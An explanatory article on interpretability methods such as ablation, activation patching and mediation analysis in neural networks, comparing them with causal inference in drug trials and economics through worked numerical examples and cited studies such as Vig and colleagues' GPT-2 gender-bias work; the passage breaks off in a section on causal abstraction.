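# Causal inference by intervention on trained neural networks, and how it differs from causal inference in the sciences

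## Causes, interventions and the parts of a trained network

Causal inference by intervention on a trained neural network means changing a value inside the network while it runs, measuring how the output changes, and inferring what that value does. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability use the method to explain the behaviour of AI systems, especially the language models behind chatbots. They took much of their vocabulary from statistics, epidemiology, economics and the philosophy of science, where people had spent decades working out when an experiment or a set of records supports a causal claim.

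The vocabulary of causal inference does not fit trained networks perfectly. A doctor only partly knows how a patient's body works, while a researcher who studies a network has every equation in it but still cannot tell from them why the network gave a particular answer. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters, and their disagreement is hard to follow without the basic terms.

### A trained network as a set of equations

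A neural network is a calculation carried out by units arranged in layers. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture or a numerical code for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed factors, adds the results, and usually applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing a negative value with zero. The last layer produces the output, which for a language model is a score for every token that might come next.

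The fixed factors are the network's parameters, also called weights. Training, an automatic procedure that adjusts the parameters over a great many examples, settles their values, and from then on they are the same for every input. An activation is the value that a unit takes while the network processes one input, so activations change whenever the input does. Here is a network small enough to write out in full:

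A = 2X

B = 5X

Y = 3A + 0·B + 1

X is the input, A and B are two units, and Y is the output. The parameters are 2, 5, 3, 0 and 1. An input of 1 gives activations of A = 2 and B = 5, and an output of Y = 7. An input of 2 gives activations of A = 4 and B = 10, and an output of Y = 13.

Networks in practical use are far larger. The biggest version of Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters. One could in principle write such a model as a single function, but Millière and Buckner argue in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that this function would be useless for explaining what the model does in any specific context. Researchers therefore try to find out what particular components do. A component may be a single unit, a whole layer, or an attention head, which is the part of a language model that lets the calculation at one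 token draw on other tokens. It may also be a direction in activation space, a weighted combination of many units that the researcher treats as one quantity. Researchers use directions because, as Millière and Buckner explain, a single unit commonly carries information about several properties, and the information about a given property is commonly spread over several units.

The three equations above already have the form that causal theorists call a structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define such a model by four ingredients:

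- background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- inner variables, whose values the model determines;
- one equation for each inner variable, which gives its value from some of the other variables;
- a probability distribution over the background variables.

In a model of a medical treatment the background variables stand for whatever the study leaves out about each patient. In a network the input plays that part. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes out the case of a network with two hidden layers, H1 and H2, each of which may contain many units:

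H1 = f1(X)

H2 = f2(H1)

Y = f3(H2)

The input X is the only background variable, and H1, H2 and Y are the inner variables. The functions f1, f2 and f3 are the structural equations, which contain the trained parameters. The probability distribution describes the inputs the researcher chooses to test the network on. Nothing random happens between input and output, so the input and the intervention together determine every activation.

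### Causes as what an intervention would change

One family of philosophical accounts ties causation to control, defining a cause as something one could use to change its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* traces these accounts from G. H. von Wright (1971) and Menzies and Price (1993), who gave free human action a central role, to the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, who replaced it with the more exact notion of an intervention.

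Woodward's position is known as interventionism. As Millière and Buckner word it, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while all other variables stay fixed. In the small network with an input of 2, changing A from 4 to 0 while X and B stay fixed lowers the output Y from 13 to 1, so A is a direct cause of Y. Changing B to any value while X and A stay fixed leaves Y at 13, so B is not a cause of Y. The input X affects Y only through A, since changing X while A is held at 4 makes no difference to Y. A variable that carries an effect in this way is called a mediator. The causal relation also has a direction, since forcing Y to equal 100 would leave A at 4.

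Pearl expresses an intervention as a change to the equations. The notation do(A = 0) means: delete the equation for A, write A = 0 in its place, and leave every other equation alone. The small network becomes

A = 0

B = 5X

Y = 3A + 0·B + 1

and one solves the new system for Y. The important part is the deletion. The input no longer has any influence on A, so if Y differs between do(A = 0) and do(A = 4), the difference can only have come from A. The idea is older than Pearl's notation. Bareinboim and colleagues trace it to econometrics in the 1940s and to Strotz and Wold, who in 1960 called the operation "wiping out" an equation.

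All this assumes that one equation can change while the others keep their form. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, a comparison of the main frameworks in statistics, call this assumption autonomy and warn that it can fail. For example, treating a patient may change how the patient behaves or how the clinic measures the outcome, either of which changes the equation for the outcome.

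### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three layers, now often called Pearl's hierarchy or the ladder of causation. The first layer, association, covers what we can expect to find after observing something. The second, intervention, covers what would happen if someone set a variable to a chosen value. The third, counterfactuals, covers how a case that has already happened would have turned out if one variable had been different.

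Bareinboim and colleagues give an invented example in which the three kinds of question have quite different answers. A quarter of the patients in a population are naturally resistant to a disease. A drug raises survival from 70 to 100 percent in resistant patients and lowers it from 30 percent to zero in the others. Doctors see hypertension but not resistance. In this population, hypertension occurs only in resistant patients, and doctors usually prescribe the drug when they find it.

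The drug lowers survival on average, since 25 percent of patients would survive if a health official gave it to everyone and 40 percent would survive if the official withheld it from everyone. Yet the drug looks excellent in the records, where 74 percent of treated patients survived and only 32 percent of untreated patients did. The records are misleading because the treated patients were mostly resistant, and resistance helped them whether or not they took the drug.

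The counterfactual question is how many of the patients who died untreated would have lived if they had taken the drug. The answer is about 2 percent. Of the untreated patients who lived, the drug would have killed roughly nine in ten. So although the drug does harm on average, the doctors were withholding it from the right people.

Interventional and counterfactual answers can differ even more, as in an example that Wang and colleagues take from an earlier textbook. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip, and you call heads and lose. Calling heads instead of tails doesn't change a player's expected winnings, so the choice has zero effect as an intervention. But given that you called heads and lost, you would have won $10,000 by calling tails.

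Anyone with the full structural causal model can calculate all of these quantities, as the drug example does from its equations. But Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all models, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one layer do not determine the answers to every question in the layers above it. Observational records alone do not determine what an intervention would do, and experimental results do not in general determine a counterfactual.

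In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the hierarchy to network research, using a language model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. If refusals tend to occur with a certain pattern of activation, the two are associated. If a researcher overwrites the pattern and the refusal rate over a set of prompts changes, the change is the result of an intervention. The counterfactual question is which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it wrongly complied with.

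Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how well the wording of published papers keeps to these distinctions. They annotated 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing the layer that the method could support with the layer that the wording suggested. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The count depends on how verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" are classified, and researchers may use these verbs loosely by habit, so Joshi and colleagues describe potential gaps and do not conclude that the findings are wrong.

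### One outcome for each case

The effect of a treatment on a case u is the difference Yt(u) − Yc(u), where Yt(u) is the outcome the case would have under the treatment and Yc(u) is the outcome it would have under the alternative, the control. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, the statistician Paul Holland (1986) called the impossibility of observing both outcomes for the same case the fundamental problem of causal inference. A ten-year-old who spends a year in a new arithmetic programme cannot also have spent that year in the old one. On this definition, an effect is always relative to some alternative, so a description of the programme's effect is incomplete without the alternative it is compared with.

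Holland distinguishes two ways around the problem. One, which he calls scientific, relies on things staying the same. I flick a light switch, see the lamp come on, flick it back, and conclude that the switch works the lamp. This assumes that the lamp's response doesn't depend on when I flick the switch (temporal stability) and that the first flick didn't alter the wiring (causal transience). Laboratory scientists may also prepare two specimens so carefully that they assume either can stand in for the other, which Holland calls unit homogeneity. These assumptions can be very plausible, though they would not be for a lamp that had been flickering all evening.

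The statistical solution gives up on the single case and aims at the average effect over a population. Some people get the treatment, others do not, and one compares the averages of the groups. The danger is that the groups differed from the start. If the treatment has the same effect on everyone, Holland's algebra splits the comparison in two:

observed difference = effect + (average outcome the treated would have had without treatment − average outcome of the untreated)

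The term in brackets is zero if the treatment is assigned at random, apart from chance differences in a small group. This is why researchers run randomised trials.

Without randomisation, researchers need further assumptions to estimate an average effect from their data. Wang and colleagues explain these assumptions using a job-training programme. People with more schooling or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol, and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. These traits are confounders, meaning that they influence both the treatment and the outcome. Under the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, the researcher has recorded enough confounders that enrolment is as good as random among people with the same recorded traits. If motivation is a confounder and nobody measured it, more data on schooling cannot establish this assumption. Hernán and Robins (2024), in the textbook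 *Causal Inference*, call the same idea exchangeability.

The treatment must also be well defined, so that the outcome observed in a person who received it is the outcome that person would have under the treatment as defined. Statisticians call this assumption consistency. Wang and colleagues give obesity as a classic case where it fails. People move above or below a body mass index of 30 through diet, exercise, surgery or illness, and there is no reason to expect each route to affect the heart equally, so the index alone does not define a treatment.

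Positivity requires that every treatment be possible for every kind of case. If all highly motivated people enrol, there is no equally motivated unenrolled person to compare them with. The assumption of no interference requires that one person's treatment not change another person's outcome. Vaccination routinely violates this assumption, because a person's risk of infection depends on whether their neighbours are vaccinated.

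Where the assumptions hold, the calculation is simple. Sort people by their recorded traits, L; within each group subtract the average outcome of those who did not enrol from that of those who did; then average the differences over the population:

average effect = E_L[ E(Y | enrolled, L) − E(Y | not enrolled, L) ]

Here E stands for an average, and E_L for an average over groups in proportion to their size.

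### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest intervention on a network is ablation. The researcher removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation, most simply with zero, and compares the output before and after. In the small network with an input of 2, ablating A changes the output from 13 to 1, while ablating B leaves it at 13. Some researchers instead use the component's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on another input, and the choice affects what the result means. Large networks contain components that behave much like B. Millière and Buckner cite studies from 2019 to 2024 in which researchers switched off many attention heads in language models with little visible effect on important kinds of performance.

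Activation patching uses values that the network produced. Millière and Buckner describe it as three runs. The researcher first gives a language model the text "The capital of France is", to which it answers "Paris", and stores the activations. She then gives it "The capital of Germany is", and it answers "Berlin". In the third run she gives it the German text again, but replaces one component's activation with the value stored from the French run. If the model now answers "Paris", or comes closer to doing so, that component carried information that affects the answer. She can repeat the third run for every component to map which ones affect the answer. Researchers also call the procedure causal tracing or interchange intervention, though they don't all use these names in the same way.

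Researchers usually report the result as a fraction. Let g be some score of the behaviour, for instance how far the model prefers "Paris" to "Berlin". Asiaee calls the run whose activations are stored the clean run and the other one the corrupted run, and defines recovery as

recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted)

with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. Zero means that the patch brought back none of the original behaviour, and one means that it brought back all of it. For the small network, let the clean run have an input of 2 (output 13) and the corrupted run an input of 1 (output 7), and let the score be the output itself. Copying A = 4 into the corrupted run gives 3·4 + 1 = 13, a recovery of 1. Copying B = 10 into it gives 7, a recovery of 0.

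### Finding information and finding a cause

Researchers also study networks without intervening on them. One way is to train a probe, a separate and usually simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from a network's activations. If the probe predicts well, the property can be decoded from those activations.

Both units of the small network pass this test perfectly, since dividing A by 2 or B by 5 gives the input. Unit B even predicts the output without error, because Y = 1.2·B + 1 in every ordinary run. A record of ordinary runs therefore gives no reason to think that A, rather than B, affects the output. Setting B to zero while keeping the input at 2 distinguishes them, because the output does not change. The input is a confounder, in the sense used in the job-training example. It drives both B and, through A, the output, so B and the output rise and fall together although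 neither affects the other. In this network, the 0 in the third equation also shows that B does not affect the output. In a network with billions of parameters, many routes may lead from a unit to the output, and no single coefficient shows whether the unit affects it.

Millière and Buckner (2024) illustrate the limits of probing with an analogy in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*. If block letters spelling a word were thrown into a pond, someone with a good enough instrument might be able to work out the word from the ripples. This would not show that the pond represents the word or does anything with it.

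Researchers can still use probes to choose where to intervene. In 2021 Ravfogel and colleagues studied how BERT, an older language model, matches verbs to subjects when a relative clause stands between them. They first trained probes to tell from the activations whether a word was inside a relative clause. Each probe defines a boundary in activation space, with words inside such clauses on one side and words outside them on the other. The researchers then moved the activations for a missing verb to one side of the boundary or the other, changing as little else as possible, and let the network finish its calculation. One edit wrongly marked the verb as inside the clause, and the other marked it as outside. If BERT used this information for agreement, linguistic theory predicted more errors after the first edit and fewer after the second. If neither edit had any effect, that would have suggested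 that the probes had found information BERT does not use for agreement.

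## The view that a network is the easiest system to study causally

Causal research on people is hard mainly because researchers cannot see all the causes and cannot repeat the same case. Anyone with a copy of a trained network has neither problem. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave an early statement of this view in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They compared a language model's input sentences to the patients in a drug study, and pointed out that Holland's fundamental problem does not arise because they could compute the output for the same sentence under any intervention they chose.

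Every step between a network's input and its output can also be observed. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes networks as complete causal graphs, which fully explain how any valid input becomes an output. The graph is the program that runs the network, so a researcher doesn't have to argue that it leaves out nothing important, as an economist must with a graph of schooling, motivation and earnings.

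So a network researcher can measure an effect on a single case. In the small network of the previous section, with an input of 2, setting A to zero lowers the output from 13 to 1. The difference of 12 is the effect for that input, measured rather than estimated. This is useful because averages can hide effects that differ in direction. Suppose that ablating a component raises some score by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half. The network researcher can see the effect on each prompt, whereas a trial of a drug with that pattern would compare two group averages and find no difference.

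The table covers the standard assumptions for a randomised drug trial, a job-training study based on existing records, and an experiment that overwrites one activation.

| | Drug trial | Job-training records | Network experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known causal graph | Biologists know part of it | The economist proposes one and argues for it | The code and parameters give all of it |
| No unmeasured confounding | Random assignment secures it, apart from chance | Holds only if the records cover motivation and every other confounder | The researcher sets the value and keeps the input the same |
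| Both outcomes of one case | One is always missing | One is always missing | Two runs give both |
| Consistency | Patients may skip doses | Courses with the same name may differ | Exact for "set this unit to 0" |
| Positivity | Any participant can land in either group | Fails if all highly motivated people enrol | The researcher can write any number into any unit |
| No interference | Fails for many vaccines | Fails if trainees take jobs that others would have got | One run leaves no trace in the next |
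| Autonomy | Treated patients may change their habits | A large programme may change how employers hire | All other equations stay as they were |

Holland's laboratory scientist had to assume temporal stability, meaning that the response does not depend on when the test is run, and causal transience, meaning that the first test does not affect later responses. The network researcher can check both assumptions by running the original input again after the experiment and seeing whether the output is the same to the last digit.

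Two cells in the last column need qualification. Consistency holds for an instruction such as "set this unit to 0", but not for a description such as "remove the idea of gender", which leaves open what to change. We can also write any number into a unit, including numbers that no input would ever produce there, so we may learn little about ordinary runs even from an exact experiment. Estimating an average effect still requires some statistics, because researchers must choose which inputs to average over and usually test only a sample of them.

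### Direct and indirect effects

The advantage is greatest in mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through a mediator and the part that does not. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease, so the drug affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin. A manufacturer that hopes to eliminate the headaches will want to know how well the drug would work without them.

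The same question for a network with one input and one mediator, h, can be worked out by hand:

h = x

y = x + 2h + 3·relu(x + h − 1)

The function relu replaces a negative number with zero and leaves other numbers alone. We change x from 0 to 1 and want to know how much of the change in y passes through h. There are four runs to do:

| Run | x | h | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
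| New x, old h | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Old x, new h | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| New x, new h | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The total effect is 6 − 0 = 6. The direct effect compares the second run with the original: x changes while h keeps the value it had before, and y rises by 1. The indirect effect compares the third run with the original: x stays at 0 while h takes the value it would have had if x had been 1, and y rises by 2. In symbols, with h(0) and h(1) for the values that h takes when x is 0 and 1,

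direct effect = y(1, h(0)) − y(0, h(0))

indirect effect = y(0, h(1)) − y(0, h(0))

The two add up to 3, and the remaining 3 of the total is the interaction. It comes from the relu term, which is zero unless x and h are both 1, so neither change alone produces it.

The direction of patching therefore matters a great deal. Copying h = 1 into the run with x = 0 raises y from 0 to 2, a third of the total effect. Copying h = 0 into the run with x = 1 lowers y from 6 to 1, five sixths of the total. Two researchers who each ran one of these experiments could disagree about the component's importance without either having made a mistake. Pearl's general rule is that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change takes x from 1 to 0 while h stays at 1, so y falls from 6 to 2 and the total effect is 2 − (−4) = 6.

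Pearl calls these effects natural because the mediator keeps the value it would have had if no one had set it. Robins and Greenland, who defined them in 1992, called them pure. A controlled direct effect instead fixes the mediator at a value the researcher picks. In the example, this effect is 1 with h fixed at 0, and 4 with h fixed at 1. Pearl illustrates the difference with a patient who takes aspirin only if given a drug, and who benefits from the drug only when taking aspirin. The natural direct effect for this patient is zero, because without the drug there is no aspirin, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin is not zero.

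The second run in the table is the hard one to carry out on a person. The patient must take the drug together with the amount of aspirin he would have taken without the drug. Doctors can give the drug and prescribe a dose of aspirin, but they would have to leave the patient untreated to learn the right dose, and they could not tell whether a guess was correct. Pearl credits Robins and Greenland with observing that one would have to test the same people twice, with and without treatment, and that two randomised groups cannot replace this. Doctors could treat a patient after a period without treatment, but they would have to assume that he and his illness had not changed in the meantime. In a network, one can run x = 0, store h, and write that value into the run with x = 1.

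Even very good experiments on people leave the answer open. Suppose an illness strikes each person only once, so there is no earlier record of how much aspirin a patient takes for it. Half of the patients would take aspirin if they were not given a certain drug, and all of them would take it if they were. Nobody recovers without taking both the drug and aspirin, and half of those who take both recover. Researchers could establish all of this by randomising the drug in one trial and both the drug and the aspirin in another.

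Suppose the patients who recover on the combination are exactly those who would take aspirin without the drug. If everyone received the drug but kept to their untreated aspirin habits, half would recover, so the natural direct effect is 50 percentage points. If the patients who recover on the combination are instead exactly those who would not take aspirin without the drug, nobody would recover, and the effect is zero. The two trials would have the same results in both cases.

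To get a single number out of such trials, researchers need a further assumption. Pearl's version is that, among people with the same recorded traits, the outcome a person would have under a given treatment and a given level of the mediator is independent of the level the mediator would have had under the other treatment. One can then weight the controlled effects by how common each level is without treatment:

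direct effect = Σ_z [E(Y | treated, z) − E(Y | untreated, z)] · P(z | untreated)

Here z ranges over the levels of the mediator, and researchers do the calculation separately within each group of people with the same traits. For the invented illness the result is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5, or 25 points, which is wrong in both of the cases above. The assumption relates what happens to a person under treatment to what happens to the same person without it. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) explains that researchers can neither enforce such an assumption by experiment nor test it.

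Researchers who would rather not make that assumption can settle for a range of possible values for the effect. According to *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015), random assignment is enough to identify the total effect but not the natural direct and indirect effects. In 2009, however, Sjölander derived bounds on the natural direct effect that require only random assignment. For the invented illness, the results of the two trials together put the direct effect between 0 and 50 points. With a network, researchers could run every case and calculate the effect exactly.

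The contrast is even sharper for an effect along a single path. Let x influence z, let x and z both influence w, and let z and w both influence y. To isolate the path from x through z and w to y, z must have its new value as an input to w and its old value as an input to y. No patient can have two values of z at once, and Pearl notes that this effect cannot be identified from data even if no hidden factor influences two of the variables. In a network, a programmer can calculate both values of z, then use the new one to calculate w and the old one to calculate y. Network researchers call this path patching.

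### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models in 2020 to find out which parts of GPT-2, a family of models OpenAI released in 2019, carry gender stereotypes. Others had edited the internal states of language models before, but Vig and colleagues adopted the definitions of direct and indirect effects from mediation analysis. Later papers often cite the 2020 paper as a source of activation patching.

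One of Vig and colleagues' prompts was "The nurse said that". They calculated a score by dividing the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, "he", by the probability of the one that fits it, "she". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a score of about 0.14. When "man" replaced "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 percent, a score of about 13.1. Vig and colleagues defined the total effect as the new score divided by the old one, minus 1, which came to 92.6 for this prompt.

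To measure the indirect effect of a neuron (a single unit), they kept the word "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the activation it had for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but kept the neuron's activation for "nurse". They combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. To study attention heads, they used longer sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, and changed "she" to "he" or the other way round.

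The average total effect over the professions was 112 in the small version of GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and 225 in the largest (about 1.5 billion). It was 0.12 in a copy of the small version with random parameters, so the bias came from training. The effects were also concentrated in a few places. Patching 10 of the small model's 144 attention heads had as much effect as patching all of them, and patching 4 percent of the neurons had as much effect as patching all the neurons.

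When Vig and colleagues patched the neurons of the small model one at a time, the effects added up to 4.0, but patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. They concluded that neurons amplify each other's effects. Some of this gap may come from how the score is calculated. Two components that each double a ratio have separate effects of 1 and 1 but a joint effect of 3, even if neither affects the other. For attention heads, the sum of the separate effects was within about 11 percent of the joint effect in every version of GPT-2.

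Vig and colleagues also found that the direct and indirect effects of a head roughly added up to the total effect. This is not generally true, as the example with x and h shows, but it holds if the mediator has the same effect whichever version of the text one starts from. They trace this condition, called no interaction, to Imai, Keele and Yamamoto's (2010) work on human mediation studies. Researchers studying people have to assume it, because it concerns outcomes that nobody can observe together. Vig and colleagues could measure both effects in GPT-2 for every head and every sentence and plot one against the other. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04 and passed through zero, though the points scattered around it (R² = 0.78).

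All these effects are exact for the prompts and edits that Vig and colleagues used, but it is less clear that they measure gender bias. Replacing "nurse" with "man" removes the profession as well as changing the gender, so a neuron could carry part of the effect because it responds to professions. The size of the effect also depends on which sentences are included. For most of the results on attention heads, Vig and colleagues dropped sentences with a negative total effect, then the quarter of the remaining sentences with the smallest effects. This left 87 of 160 sentences for the small model on the main dataset and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. Two other models that predict the next word gave similar results for attention heads. Results for BERT and related models, which fill in missing words, were mixed and depended on how the researchers scored the candidate phrases.

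The basic calculation has changed little since then. Asiaee (2026) uses a recovery fraction, the indirect effect divided by the total effect, clipped to the range 0 to 1. For h in the example above, this fraction is one third.

### Randomness, rounding and closed models

In practice, a network's output is not always as repeatable as its equations imply. The software around a language model usually converts the model's scores for the next token to probabilities and samples a token from them. Each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different token near the start can lead to a completely different answer.

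Suppose that a model refuses a certain request 30 percent of the time, and 60 percent of the time after a patch, and that a single random draw decides whether it refuses. The share of compliant runs that would have been refusals with the patch depends on how the software handles that draw. Suppose it draws a number between 0 and 1 and refuses whenever the number is below the refusal probability. If it uses the same number with and without the patch, the runs with numbers between 0.3 and 0.6 switch from compliance to refusal, and these are 0.3/0.7, or 43 percent, of the compliant runs. If it draws a new number for the patched run, the share is 60 percent. The refusal rates are the same in both cases, so we cannot use them to determine which share is right. A researcher who controls the software can store the random number and reuse it, which makes it a second background variable next to the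 input. She can also avoid the problem by measuring probabilities, as Vig and colleagues did.

Rounding is another nuisance, because computers keep a limited number of digits and the result of an addition can depend on the order. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. The chips that run large models may add in a different order depending on how many requests they are processing, so the same input can give slightly different activations from run to run. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens comes out ahead. Researchers can force a fixed order, though this often slows the computation. They can also repeat the unmodified run several times and disregard any effect no larger than the variation between repeats.

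Closed models are a much more serious limit. Many companies do not release the parameters of their leading models. An outsider can measure the total effect of a change to the input by changing the prompt and recording the answer. But she cannot store or overwrite an activation, so she cannot measure direct and indirect effects inside the model. The company may also replace the model between two of her queries without telling her, so even temporal stability becomes an assumption again. For these models, only the company's researchers and the people they give access to have the advantages in the table.

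### Whether anyone can check a counterfactual claim

Joshi and colleagues accept that ablation and patching show what an intervention does on average over a set of prompts. But they hold that counterfactual claims, about what the model would have output for one particular prompt, remain largely unverifiable without "controlled supervision". If they are right, networks lose much of their advantage over patients as subjects of causal study, because the two were supposed to differ most in what can be learned about a single case.

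One of their examples is the claim that a set of components S is necessary for a behaviour. They write it as a condition on a single input x₀:

output on x₀ with S set to 0 ≠ output on x₀

Joshi and colleagues classify this as a counterfactual claim, which the usual patching evidence does not establish and which requires a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. But the network itself is that model, so one can run both sides of the condition. In the small network with an input of 2, ablating A changes the output and ablating B does not, so only A meets the condition.

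Their more detailed argument relies on Pearl's three steps for answering a counterfactual question. The first is to infer the background conditions from what happened, the second is to change the variable of interest, and the third is to calculate the outcome under the same background conditions. In the previous section's coin example, the first step is to infer from your loss that the coin landed tails. Joshi and colleagues take a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have output if layer 5 had had the activations it has on "The Colosseum is in". They argue that standard patching carries out the second step but lacks the structural model needed for the other two.

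This seems wrong for a network without random draws. The first step exists because we usually cannot see the background conditions. Here the only background condition is the input, which the researcher typed in. The text and the parameters fully determine the internal state that led to "Paris", so she can overwrite layer 5, let the later layers run, and read off the answer. If the network uses random draws, she also needs the stored random numbers. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in language models, so they may hold their position less firmly than their summary suggests.

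Knowing the answer to a counterfactual question is not always enough to identify the causes, though. Mueller describes two ways it can mislead. One is overdetermination, where several causes are each enough to produce the effect. If Y is the larger of A and B, and both are 1, then setting only one of them to 0 leaves Y at 1. A researcher who tests one unit at a time would miss both causes. She would have to set both to 0 together to see that they matter.

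Counterfactual dependence is also not always transitive. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. His ducking depended on the boulder and his survival depended on his ducking, but his survival did not depend on the boulder, since he would also have lived if it had stayed where it was. For this reason, a search that keeps only components that affect the final output can miss earlier steps.

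An earlier study of Pythia 70M, a small language model, looked for the components with which the model continues a numbered list. It found one in the fourth layer that promotes the next number, but no components leading into it. In 2024, Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on this component's activation instead of the model's output. He found components in earlier layers that, by his reading of when they were active, detect particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. Both searches used interventions on a fully known network, but they measured effects on different outcomes.

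Joshi and colleagues' objection is much stronger when the claim is about a concept. Suppose someone asks whether the model would have refused a request if it had recognised the request as harmful. The code has no variable for this recognition, so a researcher has to choose activations to represent it, and another researcher might choose different ones. Both could intervene exactly on the activations they chose and still get different results.

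Joshi and colleagues give the example of a direction in activation space that researchers label "honesty" because it matches people's labels on a set of texts. If the honest texts in the set are also the formal ones, the label "formality" fits the direction just as well. Changing the activations along that direction shows exactly what the model would then have output on a given prompt, but not whether this is what it would have output if it were more honest or if it were more formal. To separate the two, researchers need texts in which honesty and formality vary independently, which they can't get by rerunning the network on the old texts.

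## The view that the difficulty moves to choosing the variables

On this view, full access to a network moves the hard part of causal inference from finding the equations to deciding which groups of activations to treat as variables. A network researcher already has every equation, but the variables in them are unlabeled numbers, such as the activation of unit 1,207 in layer 9. An economist who studies schooling and earnings has the opposite problem, because she knows what her variables mean before she collects any data but does not know the equations that connect them.

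People who hold this view accept everything in the table comparing trials, records and networks. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) wrote that the usual problems of unobserved causes "simply do not arise" in a network, and that the challenge is to find the high-level regularities. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) compare networks to the weather or an economy, where many small quantities affect one another in complicated ways. People understand such systems through a few large-scale variables, such as air pressure or inflation. Nobody has yet worked out what the large-scale variables are in a network.

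### Two kinds of cholesterol

Badly chosen variables also cause problems outside neural networks. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) gives an example with invented numbers. Doctors measure total cholesterol, which is made up of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
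| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

HDL is high in 20 percent of people and LDL in 40 percent, independently of each other, so the risk in the whole population is about 48 percent. Suppose a health official wants to set everyone's total cholesterol to medium. A drug that does this by raising HDL and lowering LDL reduces the risk to 10 percent, while one that lowers HDL and raises LDL increases it to 80 percent. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomised trial of one drug would not show that the other leads to a different risk. Existing records don't show the effect of either drug, because people whose total is already medium include some with high HDL and low LDL and others with the reverse, and their combined risk is about 61 percent.

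The failure of consistency in the earlier obesity example also seems to have occurred in real research. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) reports that some diet experiments found that raising total cholesterol led to less heart disease, while others found that it led to more.

A coarse variable can also be suitable. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease is 10 percent with a low total, 30 percent with a medium total and 80 percent with a high total, whatever kind of cholesterol makes it up. Setting the total to medium now has a definite effect on heart disease, but its effect on another disease that depends only on HDL is still ambiguous. So whether total cholesterol is a suitable variable depends on the outcome being explained.

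### Two models and a map between them

The theory of causal abstraction makes this exact. It starts with a detailed model, a simple model and an alignment map, τ, which turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one. For a gas, τ might turn the motions of all the particles into a temperature and a pressure. A second function, ω, turns interventions on the detailed model into interventions on the simple one. Rubenstein and colleagues call the simple model an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention I,

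τ(outcome of I in the detailed model) = outcome of ω(I) in the simple model

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe the condition as requiring that two procedures always give the same result. The first is to intervene on the detailed model and then translate the outcome. The second is to translate the intervention and then carry it out on the simple model. When the condition holds, translating and intervening are said to commute.

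Here is a detailed model with four variables:

b1 = a1 + 2·a2

b2 = 3·a1 + 2·a2

The simple model has only two variables, the average of the a's (A) and the average of the b's (B), with the equation B = 4A. Setting a1 = 1 and a2 = 3 gives b1 = 7 and b2 = 9, so A is 2 and B is 8, as the simple model predicts. Setting a1 = 3 and a2 = 1 gives b1 = 5 and b2 = 11, so B is 8 again. The equation holds for any values of a1 and a2, because each adds four times its own value to the sum of the b's.

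If we change the second equation to b2 = 3·a1 + 5·a2, the first setting gives B = 12.5 and the second gives B = 9.5, although A is 2 both times. A is now like total cholesterol in the first example, and no equation can give B in terms of A alone.

Whether the simple model matches the detailed one also depends on which interventions are allowed. Setting a1 while leaving a2 to its own causes does not fix A, so the simple model has no matching intervention. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that the transformations they prove exact would no longer be exact if they allowed more interventions. They also require that if one intervention only adds to another, its translation under ω only adds to the other's translation.

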